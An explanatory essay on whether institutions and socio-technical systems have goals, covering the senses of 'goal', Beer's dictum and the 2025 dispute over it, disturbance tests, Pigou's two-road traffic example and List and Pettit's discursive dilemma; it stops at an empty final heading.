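# Whether large systems of people and machines have goals, and how far observers can know them

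## What it means to say that a system is trying to do something

Companies, states and public agencies consist of many people, but speakers describe them with verbs that primarily apply to one person. They might say that a company wants to enter a market, that a state is trying to avoid a war, or that an agency has lost its mind after a run of bizarre decisions. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and engineers disagree about what would make such sentences true, partly because they mean different things by a goal.

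Most people find it natural to say that a company intends something. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate statements about an invented firm, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The statement that Acme intends to release a new product in January averaged 6.6. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the exercise with 51 students in Pittsburgh and found 6.5. A separate group of their students gave 6.7 to the statement that Acme is building a new factory, so the intention sounded about as natural as the building project. The statement that Acme is feeling excruciating pain scored 1.6. But these ratings measure how natural a sentence sounds, and a sentence such as "the sun goes down" can sound natural without being literally true.

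On the simplest reading, a company has no intentions of its own, and "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for a statement about Microsoft's managers, board members or shareholders. The philosopher Christian List describes this view in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* in order to argue against it. The shorthand works well enough for a small board that has just voted to enter a new market. Even if every director privately thinks the move is a mistake, each has agreed to it, and "the company intends to enter" can report that agreement. The shorthand works less well when nobody made the decision, as when a result comes out of a form, a deadline and a computer program that separate offices designed in different years.

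In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is also useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. The same test can be applied to a company. Someone who learns that a person wants to enter a market can infer that she will look for another way in if the first one closes, and that she will give up something else to get there. If the same inferences hold for a company, saying that the company wants to enter the market is informative, whoever or whatever inside the company makes it true.

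### Socio-technical systems

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, rules and machines that together produce results none of them produces alone. IEEE's *Sociotechnical systems* traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London, who studied British coal mines and documented how mechanised longwall mining disrupted the small, self-managing teams that had worked effectively underground. Ropohl (1999), in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, widened the idea from working conditions in industry to technology in general. Systems engineers often use the term more narrowly. In one of their reference works, SEBoK, the entry *Sociotechnical System (glossary)* covers systems that someone intentionally designed to include people, which would exclude institutions that developed without such a design.

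Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) use civil aviation as their standard example in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*. A tyre on an aircraft's landing gear works without an operator, while an aeroplane needs a pilot. Civil aviation needs pilots, air-traffic controllers and maintenance staff, as well as licensing bodies, insurers, banks and laws. Without these, they doubt that the hardware would be a system at all, since it is hard to name any technical relation that connects a runway to a luggage belt and a booking computer. They also distinguish people who perform a task inside the system, such as pilots, whom an autopilot could in principle replace, from people who use the system, such as passengers, whom it would be absurd to automate.

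Kroes and colleagues draw a system's boundary around whatever the system needs for its intended function and a designer could change. They admit that this rule works best for components and simple devices. An airport has many stakeholders who disagree about what it is for, and none of them can impose their view on the others. The people who work in it also keep redesigning it. An airport therefore has no single maker who can tell us its purpose, as a clock does.

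### Whether, which, and who can tell

People arguing about what an institution is trying to do often treat three separate questions as one: whether it has goals at all, what they are, and whether anyone can find out.

Whether a system has goals is a separate question from whether observers can tell what they are. The others at a poker table don't doubt that a player has aims, but they may have no idea whether she is trying to win this hand or to lose it cheaply and mislead them about the next. In McCarthy's main example, by contrast, someone has the complete listing of a computer program. That person could work out the program's behaviour in any environment by simulation, without using the notion of belief, and so could know everything about the mechanism without settling whether the program has goals. McCarthy thought there were still good reasons to describe the program in terms of beliefs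 and goals. For instance, its state at a given moment may be impossible to observe directly, or the simulation may run a billion times too slowly to be useful.

He also warned that ascribing goals to society always produces a highly incomplete system, in which observations and laws at the level of goals are not enough to predict behaviour at that level, even where the underlying details determine it. A correct account of a state's goals will therefore leave much of its conduct unexplained, and one failed prediction is weak evidence that the state has no goals. If an observer cannot tell what a ministry is trying to do, it may have a concealed aim, several conflicting aims, or none, and these can look much alike from outside.

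### Four senses of "goal"

Whether a particular system is trying to do something depends on which sense of "trying" is meant. A *control goal* is a state that a system's behaviour adjusts to reach or keep when something disturbs it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a control goal, because it turns the heating on when an open window cools the room. A *selected function* is an effect that explains why the thing producing it exists or persists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a selected function, because it explains why animals have hearts.

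An *as-if goal* is a quantity that a system's behaviour happens to maximise or minimise, whether or not anything in the system represents that quantity. In the textbook model of a competitive market, trade settles where the total gain to buyers and sellers is largest, although each trader pursues only his own gain and nobody tracks the total. An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, which guides action together with beliefs about how to do it. A person who intends to catch the 8.15 train sets an alarm, and takes a taxi if she believes the bus will be late.

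A system can have a goal in one of these senses but not in another. A pond fed by a stream and drained by an outlet returns to its old level after a storm, because more water leaves when the pond is deep. This meets the definition of a control goal, but the pond does not exist because it holds that level, so holding it is not a selected function. A heart has the selected function of pumping blood, but it does not maximise the volume pumped, since a resting heart pumps far less than it could. The market has an as-if goal but no commitment to anything. Having a goal in the last sense does not imply having one in the earlier senses either. A man may sincerely intend to save money while his debts grow every month and nothing he does steadies his bank balance or makes it as large as possible.

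Selected function is the hardest of the four senses to apply to institutions. Biologists speak of functions without implying any intention, whereas philosophers usually explain an artefact's function by the intentions of its designers or users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, no broadly accepted account covers both, and Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory remains the most comprehensive attempt. Institutions fit neither case neatly, since a form may exist because a minister ordered it, or because it once helped an office pass an audit and has survived every reorganisation since. The definition above depends only on what explains the form's existence or persistence, so it covers both histories without deciding which theory of function is right. Anyone who accepts the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does still has to say which of the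 four senses of "purpose" they mean.

### What an agent needs

A system can have a goal in one of these senses without being an agent. List gives three minimal conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs. It also has states that specify how things should be, which function as desires or goals. And it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants to drink some, and goes to the kitchen. Neither the belief nor the desire alone would explain why he goes. An intention requires somewhat more than this minimum, because it involves a commitment as well as an aim.

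On a generous reading, a thermostat meets these conditions, since its sensor registers the temperature, its dial sets the aim and its switch acts on the difference. McCarthy accepted this, and wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) requires more in *Five elements of group agency*. He points out that a sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, yet it would be implausible to count it as an agent. In his view, an agent has to pursue its goal across circumstances that vary much more than the angle of the sun, and adjust what it does to each of them. He describes a simple robot whose only task is to set fallen objects upright on a table. It scans for bottles, cups and glasses lying on their sides, and adjusts its approach and grip to the size, shape and distance of each.

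Pettit's requirement is the better guide for institutions because it concerns what a system would do if circumstances changed. He observes that bathers who form a human chain to reach a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A corporation has procedures for making new plans in new situations, so there is often a fact about what it would do. People have long disputed whether this makes it a *group agent*, an organised group that acts on its own beliefs and goals.

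When a system has separate representations and aims, a bad result does not necessarily mean that it had a bad aim. The robot, for example, may misjudge where the bottle is because of poor light, or it may see the bottle correctly and knock it to the floor. In neither case would anyone conclude that its aim was to put the bottle on its side.

List and the philosopher Daniel Dennett disagree about what successful interpretation proves. Dennett's *intentional stance* is the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything that can be predicted well and extensively this way is an intentional system by definition. List treats the same success only as good evidence that a thing meets the three conditions. Their verdicts can differ only when that evidence misleads. If a firm behaved like a shrewd competitor for years, but it then turned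 out that nothing in the firm had kept track of its competitors, List could say that observers had been wrong about it, while Dennett's criterion leaves less room to say so.

### The benefits agency

An imaginary benefits agency consists of staff, a rulebook and software that processes claims. It refuses any claim with a missing document. Many of the people it refuses for this reason are entitled to the money but have lost a payslip or never got a reply from a landlord. Is the agency trying to save money, trying but failing to pay the right people, or not trying to do anything?

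All three descriptions fit the refusals, and the four senses of "goal" can give four different answers about the same office. If managers lengthen the list of required documents whenever spending rises above the budget, and shorten it when spending falls, then a level of spending is a control goal of the agency. If the rule began as a measure against fraud, and successive governments kept it because it made applicants easier to sort, then its selected function is sorting, even if no current employee knows the history. Refusing incomplete claims unread may also happen to minimise the staff time spent on each claim, even though nobody has ever calculated that time. And the management board may have sincerely resolved to pay everyone who is entitled, believing that the document rule identifies them. All of this can be true at once. If it is, "the agency is trying to save money" is true in one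 sense and false in another, and two critics who disagree about it may both have the facts right.

Senior officials could know about the wrongful refusals without aiming at them. Pettit distinguishes what people do deliberately from what they do only knowingly. A climber who sets out for dangerous mountains foresees the risk to his health and may regret it, but taking that risk is not his purpose. Officials may likewise foresee that the rule will turn away entitled people, and keep it for some other reason.

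Under the conditions of agency, where the fault lies depends on what, if anything, the agency is trying to do. If it is trying to pay the right people, it must represent who those people are, and the error is in that representation, because it treats a gap in the file as a lack of entitlement. If it is trying to save money, its information may be perfectly accurate, and it has a different aim. If it is not trying to do anything, the clerks and ministers have aims of their own, and the agency as a whole resembles the sunflower, responding in one fixed way to one kind of input.

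A change of circumstances could help to distinguish these three possibilities. Suppose the tax office offers to supply missing payslips for free. An agency that aims to pay the right people has good reason to accept. One that aims to limit spending has reason to decline, or to accept and then ask for another document. An agency with no aim will keep refusing until somebody happens to change the software. But an agency that declined the offer might only have been obeying a law on the privacy of tax records.

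## Telling a system's purpose from its side effects

A benefits agency pays some people, refuses others, employs clerks, fills filing cabinets and heats an office building. To work out what the agency is for, an observer has to pick out one or two of these effects and treat the rest as side effects. Its managers can say which effects they intend, but they may be mistaken or insincere. Engineers and philosophers have therefore looked for a way to identify a system's purpose from what it does. An early and influential proposal came out of weapons research in the Second World War.

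### Purpose as the correction of error

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) tries to define purpose without examining an object's internal workings. It considers only the object's output, meaning any change the object produces in its surroundings, and how that output depends on outside events. Under its definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time,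 to something else.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and used examples to make it more definite. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose, or fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, has a purpose of its own because it uses *negative feedback*, in which the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. If the torpedo points to the left of a ship, signals from the ship make it turn right, and the correction shrinks as the error does.

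Feedback can also go wrong and make a system miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too far, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water, but whose hand shakes more as the glass nears the mouth, spilling the water. Someone who recorded only the spill might conclude that the patient intended it, but the hand's swings centre on the mouth. An agency that tightens its rules after every fraud scandal and loosens them after every story of hardship may similarly be swinging around a target it never hits.

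### Goals whose object does not exist

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every term in the essay. He noted, for instance, that its definition of behaviour covers an object that stands perfectly still while others move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their essay. In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor raised the more lasting difficulty that people pursue things that do not exist.

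The philosopher Matthew Tugby illustrates the difficulty with scientists who search for an element they have no hope of finding. A missing element sends out no signals, so nothing from the goal can correct the search, and the scientists can never have any relation to it. Tugby (2024) adds in *Teleology* that the same problem arises for every goal a system fails to reach. When his baby son cried at night and nobody woke, the crying could have been for milk, play or a cuddle. If having a goal is only a pattern of successful behaviour, then in such cases there is no fact about what the goal was.

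Taylor's solution was to explain purposeful behaviour by a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, since people can want and believe in things that do not exist. Later defenders of the cybernetic view tried to avoid mentioning desires. One proposal is that a system's goal depends on what it would do in other circumstances. A dog pawing at the door of a cave, for example, has the goal of leaving if it would leave when the door opened. But Tugby points out that the dog might feel the freezing air outside and decide to stay, even though it had been trying to get out. Another proposal is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, as the position of a thermostat's dial represents a temperature. Critics find it absurd that a thermostat could literally represent anything to itself. The proposal is more plausible for institutions. When a government searches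 for weapons that another country does not have, its orders, budgets and search plans describe the weapons, and an observer can learn from them what the search is for.

### Beer's dictum

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), the British management consultant Stafford Beer describes a car company that supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage had fixed the old ones. Beer guessed that for the company this was a system for tying up as little capital as possible in parts. For him as a customer, it was a system for not supplying them. He also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, because he lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and the small diesel train that took him there was full of noisy tourists and had no smoking carriage.

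Beer acknowledged that such examples may be absurd. He used them to argue that the observer imputes a purpose to a system, so a company and its customer can impute different ones. This is very different from the claim that every system has one true purpose, which its owners hide.

Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and that there is no point in claiming that its purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". In a 2001 lecture at the University of Valladolid, he called this dictum "bald fact" and a better starting point for understanding than attributions of good intention, prejudices about what to expect, moral judgement or ignorance of the circumstances. Because his list includes moral judgement as well as good intention, the dictum supports accusing managers of malice no more than it supports taking their mission statement at face value.

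Later writers have often stated Beer's claim more strongly. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises readers to assume that "the machine is never broken" and that an institution's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. Describing the results as designed brings back the designers' intentions, which Beer wanted to set aside.

### The dispute of 2025

In April 2025 the writer Scott Alexander attacked the dictum on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that, read literally, it implies that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, that the Ukrainian army exists to be stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and that New York's buses exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. In fact the hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The army tries to win, but so does its opponent. The buses emit carbon dioxide as a side effect of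 carrying people. He added that in any war with a winner and a loser, the dictum would imply that the losing army's purpose was to lose.

Alexander also complained about how people use the phrase. He said nobody uses it to show that airlines exist to transport people by plane. When he searched for it on X, most users were praising it without applying it to anything. Those who did apply it usually claimed that a system's worst effect was its purpose.

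Some replies tried to separate the dictum's meanings. A programmer who writes as nelhage distinguished engineering advice from a way of inferring motives. The advice is to reason about the parts of a system from what they actually do, such as whether a program logs a message, rather than from what they are supposed to do. As nelhage says, this is close to a truism, and nothing in Alexander's examples is evidence against it. The inference is that if a system keeps doing harm, its designers or operators may well intend the harm. nelhage considers this a useful rule of thumb, to be weighed against what else is known about the case.

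Alexander answered his commenters later that April in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the dictum. The most common defence was that when a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. He agreed, but objected that the phrase presents this as the only possible explanation. He described a naive view, that failing systems always do their best, and a paranoid view, that somebody at the top always wants the failure. He contrasted both with a balanced view, that failure has many causes and one has to investigate to find them.

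His best argument is against Beer's remark about constant failure. Iran's intelligence service has consistently failed to keep Israel from infiltrating and attacking its nuclear programme. But if we assume that preventing this is the service's purpose, we can predict that it vets security staff and tries to intercept Israeli communications. Without that assumption, we have no reason to expect espionage rather than some unrelated activity. So a purpose that a system never achieves can still explain most of what it does, and Beer's remark is false if "purpose" has its ordinary meaning.

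Aashish Reddy, one of the commenters, defended the dictum for cases in which the bad results come from a system's own incentives. For example, a civil service may say it wants rapid, innovative change while it rewards caution and slowness. Alexander replied that "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms, and that one can say the civil service has the goal of change but its incentives prevent it. Reddy argued in a longer response, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, that individuals have goals whereas systems have purposes. The founders, present leaders and staff of an institution may all want different things, and he doubted that the institution's purpose could be an average that none of them holds.

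Part of this disagreement is about words, but the substantial part is about Reddy's proposal that a system's results reveal its purpose when it could get different results by changing its own structure. This condition is too easy to meet. Almost any hospital could cure a few more patients by reorganising its wards, but its managers may not know how or may lack the money.

### The strongest version, and the benefits agency

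The dictum is most defensible as a rule about evidence. Suppose that a system regularly produces a result that conflicts with its stated purpose, and that the people who could change it know this and have an effective, affordable remedy but do not use it for years. The stated purpose then does not by itself explain why the system keeps its present form, and an observer should look for something else that does. The rule does not apply to the cancer hospital, which has no remedy for the patients it loses. If a bus company could afford electric buses but kept buying diesel ones, the rule would apply, but an observer could conclude only that the company puts something else ahead of cleaner air.

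The benefits agency, which refuses any claim with a missing document, can meet all of these conditions. Suppose auditors report that a third of the people refused under this rule are entitled to the money. Two offices then try telephoning applicants before refusing them. Wrongful refusals fall by half, and the calls cost less than the appeals they prevent. The board ends the trial and does not repeat it. The board's wish to pay everyone who is entitled then cannot fully explain the rule.

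The rest of the explanation is still unknown. The board may fear for its budget, or the calls may have made the offices miss a deadline for processing claims. Or perhaps the agency pays for the calls while the courts save the money on appeals, so nobody who could continue the trial had a financial reason to. In that case, wrongful refusals persist even though nobody wants them.

### Blocking an effect to see what happens

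A more direct method, the *disturbance test*, is to interfere with an effect and see whether the system restores it. If the system compensates, the effect is a control goal. The idea goes back to the cybernetic tradition, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls the property being tested "persistence". A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

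If a burst water main closes an avenue in New York, dispatchers send the buses down another street, and if a bus breaks down, they send a replacement. The system compensates when something blocks transport. But if the city fits cleaner engines and emissions fall, no dispatcher sends out extra buses to bring emissions back up. Transport is therefore a control goal of the bus system and emitting carbon dioxide is not, even though the system does both.

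The test also works for a case Alexander invented, in which a government department exists to emit carbon dioxide and people sometimes ride motorcycles along its network of pipes. The department and the system he compared it with both move people and emit gas, and he asked what makes them different if not their aims. Observers can use the test to answer him without reading anyone's mind or counting tonnes of gas and passengers. The department will open another pipe if one is blocked, but it will do nothing if the motorcyclists stop coming.

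A system can have a goal without achieving it, and how it responds to changes is evidence of what the goal is. If a drug runs out, a cancer hospital's doctors look for a substitute. If a better drug raises the cure rate from two-thirds to three-quarters, nobody tries to lower it again. Likewise, the Ukrainian army would not retreat after a breakthrough to restore the stalemate.

Systems also restore their means, which complicates the test. If a bus depot's diesel supplier goes bankrupt, the managers find another supplier, and service and emissions both return to their old levels. To tell a means from an end, the tester has to block the suspected means while leaving another way to reach the end. If someone gives the depot electric buses that run as well and as cheaply, and the managers stop buying diesel, then burning diesel was only a means.

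The same method can separate the purpose of the benefits agency's refusals from their side effects. Suppose a court orders the agency to accept landlords' letters in place of leases, and more claims succeed. A few months later the agency introduces a new identity check, and refusals return to their old level. This suggests that the agency is holding something steady, which could be the number of refusals or the amount of money spent. If unemployment then falls and spending drops as a result, an agency that controls spending can relax the check, while one that controls refusals will keep it.

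The test is too easy to pass, and it sometimes picks out the wrong goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, yet nobody thinks it is trying to get there. He considers several extra conditions that might exclude such cases and finds that none works. One is that at least two independent forces must restore the state. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets this condition, and adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. Bedau concludes that the missing condition is value, since the marble's return to the bottom does nobody any good. If a creature used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's movements would serve a goal.

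Bedau's proposal doesn't help much with institutions, because nearly everything they do benefits somebody. Wrongful refusals, for example, save taxpayers money. Some philosophers take a more useful approach and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so that a system is more goal-directed if it can overcome a wider range of disturbances. A marble in a bowl overcomes only one kind, returning to the bottom after any push that doesn't knock it out. An agency that returns to the same refusal rate after a court ruling, a change of software and a doubling of its staff has overcome three very different kinds.

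An example that Tugby takes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring shows the other weakness. A bird of prey chases its victims persistently but has a consistent fault in its aim, so it usually wounds them instead of killing them. By the disturbance test, its goal is to wound. Clerks who have learned a mistaken definition of entitlement could mislead an observer in the same way. They will keep refusing the same people whatever changes around them, sincerely believing that they are applying the law.

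### Effects that explain why something persists

The disturbance test shows how a system behaves now, but not why it exists. In the 1973 paper *Functions*, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is to do Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. This distinguishes functions from lucky accidents. A book in someone's pocket may stop a bullet, but people don't carry books for that reason. Similarly, a city keeps paying for buses because they carry people, not because they emit carbon dioxide.

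In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. In his example, a hose leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. Similarly, a badly designed form in an institution may generate so many queries that the staff who could redesign it never have time to. By any definition that counts whatever explains a thing's persistence as its function, keeping staff busy is a selected function of the form, even though it benefits nobody and nobody wants it.

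Social scientists often make a different mistake. They see that a practice benefits someone and infer that it exists because of that benefit. The social theorist Jon Elster attacked this inference in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a practice's function for a group explains the practice only if the effect benefits the group, the people who produce the effect do not intend it, and the group does not recognise that the practice causes it. The effect must also maintain the practice by a causal feedback loop that runs through the group. Elster found that functional explanations in social science usually leave out this loop. Some economists do supply one by arguing that competition bankrupts firms with unprofitable habits, so the surviving firms behave as if they maximised profit, whether or not any manager has calculated the best policy.

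Several explanations offered in the 2025 dispute did not identify a feedback loop. One commenter cited the "iron law" that an organisation set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. Alexander asked in reply whether abolishing the fire department would reduce the number of fires. To answer him, a defender of the law would have to show that a particular agency's budget grows with the problem and that this affects what its staff do.

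Another commenter held that his government had deliberately raised house prices to benefit owners. Alexander listed other causes, including residents who want to keep their suburbs quiet and environmentalists who oppose building on open land. He also argued that if owners cared mainly about property values, they would support rules that allow denser building, because such rules usually make their land more valuable. In his experience they mostly don't. This argument applies a disturbance test to a supposed motive by checking whether people accept what they are said to want when it is offered by another route. If owners did knowingly vote for higher prices, ordinary self-interest would explain the result without reference to functions.

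### Official and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow's distinction between official and operative goals long predates this dispute and resolves part of it. *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) defines an organisation's official goals as those stated in its charter, annual reports and leaders' speeches, and its operative goals as the ends it pursues through its actual operating policies. Operative goals may be means to the official ones, be unrelated to them or undermine them. Perrow thought that they depend largely on which group dominates the organisation. In a hospital, this may be the trustees, the doctors or the administrators, and each group will favour different policies under the same charter.

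An organisation's operative goals need not be secret. The benefits agency's official goal is to pay everyone who is entitled. If its managers lose their bonuses whenever more than a tenth of claims take longer than ten days, one of its operative goals is to close files within ten days, and a chart on the office wall may show this target. Wrongful refusals are a by-product of pursuing that goal, since refusing an incomplete claim is the fastest way to close it. In Reddy's civil service, the official goal is rapid change and an operative goal is to avoid mistakes. Using Perrow's terms, Reddy can make his point about incentives while keeping the ordinary meaning of "purpose", as Alexander wanted.

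### Two roads and a quantity nobody cares about

Some results of collective behaviour are stable and predictable although they serve no official, operative or private goal. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed an example in 1920. In a simple modern version, two roads connect the same two towns. One always takes 1 hour. The other is short but narrow, and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. If half the drivers use it, it takes half an hour, and if all of them do, it takes an hour.

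Each driver wants only to arrive sooner. As long as x is below 1, the narrow road is faster, so drivers on the wide road switch. They stop switching when x = 1, with everyone on the narrow road and everyone taking an hour. The process behaves as if it were minimising the quantity

x²/2 + 1 − x,

which falls steadily from 1 when x = 0 to 1/2 when x = 1. The reason is that its slope is x − 1, exactly the change in travel time for a driver who moves to the narrow road. Every move that saves the driver time therefore lowers the quantity, and the drivers stop moving only when it can go no lower. No driver calculates it or would care about it if told.

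What the drivers might care about is the total travel time. A share x takes x hours each and the remaining 1 − x take 1 hour each, so the total is

x² + (1 − x) = x² − x + 1.

Total travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75, compared with 1 when everyone uses the narrow road. The slope of the total is 2x − 1, which exceeds the slope of the other quantity by x. That difference is the delay that one more car causes to the share x of drivers already on the narrow road. Drivers ignore this delay because it falls on other people. At x = 1/2, half the drivers would take 30 minutes and the other half would take an hour, so nobody would be worse off than when everyone uses the narrow road. But the arrangement would not last, because drivers on the wide road could save time by switching.

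Saying that this traffic "wants" to fill the narrow road predicts its behaviour accurately. The statement even passes the disturbance test, because if the police divert a tenth of the cars for a week, they will return as soon as the police leave. But it doesn't follow that the result is good for the drivers, or that any of them is trying to bring it about. The same caution applies to statements about what a market "wants". In the textbook market, trade maximises the total gain to buyers and sellers, which people have reason to care about. That depends on the assumption that traders impose no costs on anyone else, and the drivers on the narrow road do. Nor is x²/2 + 1 − x the only candidate for what the traffic minimises, since (1 − x)² is also least when x = 1.

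An as-if goal can also change while everyone's wishes stay the same. Suppose the authorities charge a toll on the narrow road, and every driver considers the toll as bad as half an hour's delay. The narrow road now costs x + 1/2 and the wide one still costs 1, so drivers stop switching when half of them are on the narrow road (x = 1/2). Their choices now minimise x²/2 − x/2 + 1, which is half the total travel time plus a constant. Each driver still wants only to keep their own costs down, but the traffic behaves as if its goal were to minimise total travel time.

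## Whether organised groups have intentions of their own

Traffic can behave as if it were minimising a quantity unknown to its drivers, but nobody thinks the traffic intends to do so. Courts, committees and companies are better candidates for having intentions because they deliberate, vote and act on the result. When a group votes, it can reach a decision that none of its members agrees with. This is a problem for the view that a company's intention is only shorthand for the intentions of its directors or owners, because that view requires at least some of them to share it.

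### A decision that every member rejects

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found an early version of the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct broke it. The first judge finds that there was a valid contract but no breach. The second finds that the conduct would have been a breach, but that the contract was invalid. The third finds against the defendant on both points. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by 2 to 1. If they vote on each point and decide the case from the results, he loses, because each point goes against him by 2 to 1.

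In the court, one judge does think the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe a case in which nobody agrees with the result. The employees of a company that they own themselves consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree beforehand that they should do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and only then. Three employees judge as follows:

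| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker reasons correctly, rejecting one premise and therefore the sacrifice. Only the bottom row is inconsistent, because a different pair of workers forms the majority for each premise.

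List and Pettit call the company's problem a *discursive dilemma*. If the company votes on every question, it accepts all three premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If it treats its votes on the premises as binding, it gives up the pay rise and acts on a judgement that no member holds.

### Why a different voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the problem does not depend on majority voting. They considered every possible *aggregation procedure*, or rule for turning the members' judgements into one set of judgements for the group. They assumed that the group has at least two members and that its agenda contains two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial, "not both".

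Each member's judgements meet three standards. They are complete, so that for every proposition on the agenda the member accepts either it or its negation. They are consistent, so that she never accepts both. And they are deductively closed, so that she accepts anything on the agenda that follows from other things she accepts. List and Pettit asked whether a procedure can always give the group judgements that meet the same standards, while satisfying three conditions:

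- *Universal domain*: the procedure has to work for every possible combination of members' judgements. It cannot rely on the members happening to agree.
- *Anonymity*: the result has to stay the same if the members swap their judgements with one another, so nobody's opinion counts for more than anyone else's.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition has to depend only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group has to accept both or neither.

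No procedure for combining members' judgments can satisfy anonymity and systematicity and always give the group complete and consistent judgments. In a group of three, for example, the first member might accept both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. Two members then accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three of these propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept both "not P" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

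The same argument works for any larger odd number of members if the extra members come in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither. With an even number, members can split equally between "P and Q" and "not both", and the group then has to accept both of these judgements or neither. The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also covers other rules, such as those that require two-thirds support. The theorem is a counterpart to Kenneth Arrow's better-known result about combining preferences, but it concerns logically connected judgements.

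### How groups stay consistent

Real groups often do hold consistent views. List and Pettit explain this by asking which of the requirements each kind of group gives up.

Some groups give up universal domain by discussing a question until their members' opinions fall into a pattern. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Majority voting then gives the group the same judgements as the member in the middle, and they are consistent because hers are. The three workers cannot line up this way, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a premise that the other two accept.

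Other groups give up anonymity and let one person or a small board decide, as companies do when they leave matters to their directors. A group can also give up completeness by endorsing only what a very large majority supports. If it votes on k propositions, requiring the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, even if each proposition has different opponents. Since that member's judgements are consistent, the group's are too. The workers vote on four propositions, so they would need more than three-quarters, which in a group of three means everyone. They would reject the sacrifice but have no common view on the danger, the device or the pay. List and Pettit think most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done.

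The workers give up systematicity if they vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. This always yields a consistent answer, but the workers have to agree on which propositions are the premises, which they cannot determine by logic. One worker could argue that one of the three premises must be false because everybody opposes the sacrifice.

A group that pursues a purpose for years can face the dilemma even if it votes on connected questions on different days. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. The party refuses to borrow, so if it cuts taxes and raises defence spending, it must also cut other spending. One member wants all three. A second wants only the tax cut, and a third wants only the extra defence spending. A majority therefore supports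 the tax cut, a majority supports the extra defence spending, and a majority opposes cuts to other spending.

By September the party has to either overrule its majority on other spending or break a promise that a majority still supports. If it always keeps its earlier promises, its programme depends on the order of the votes. In the order just described, it ends up with all three policies. If it had first voted to protect other spending, it could then have cut taxes or raised the defence budget, whichever came to a vote first, but not both. The same members can thus produce three different programmes without changing their minds.

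### A mind of its own

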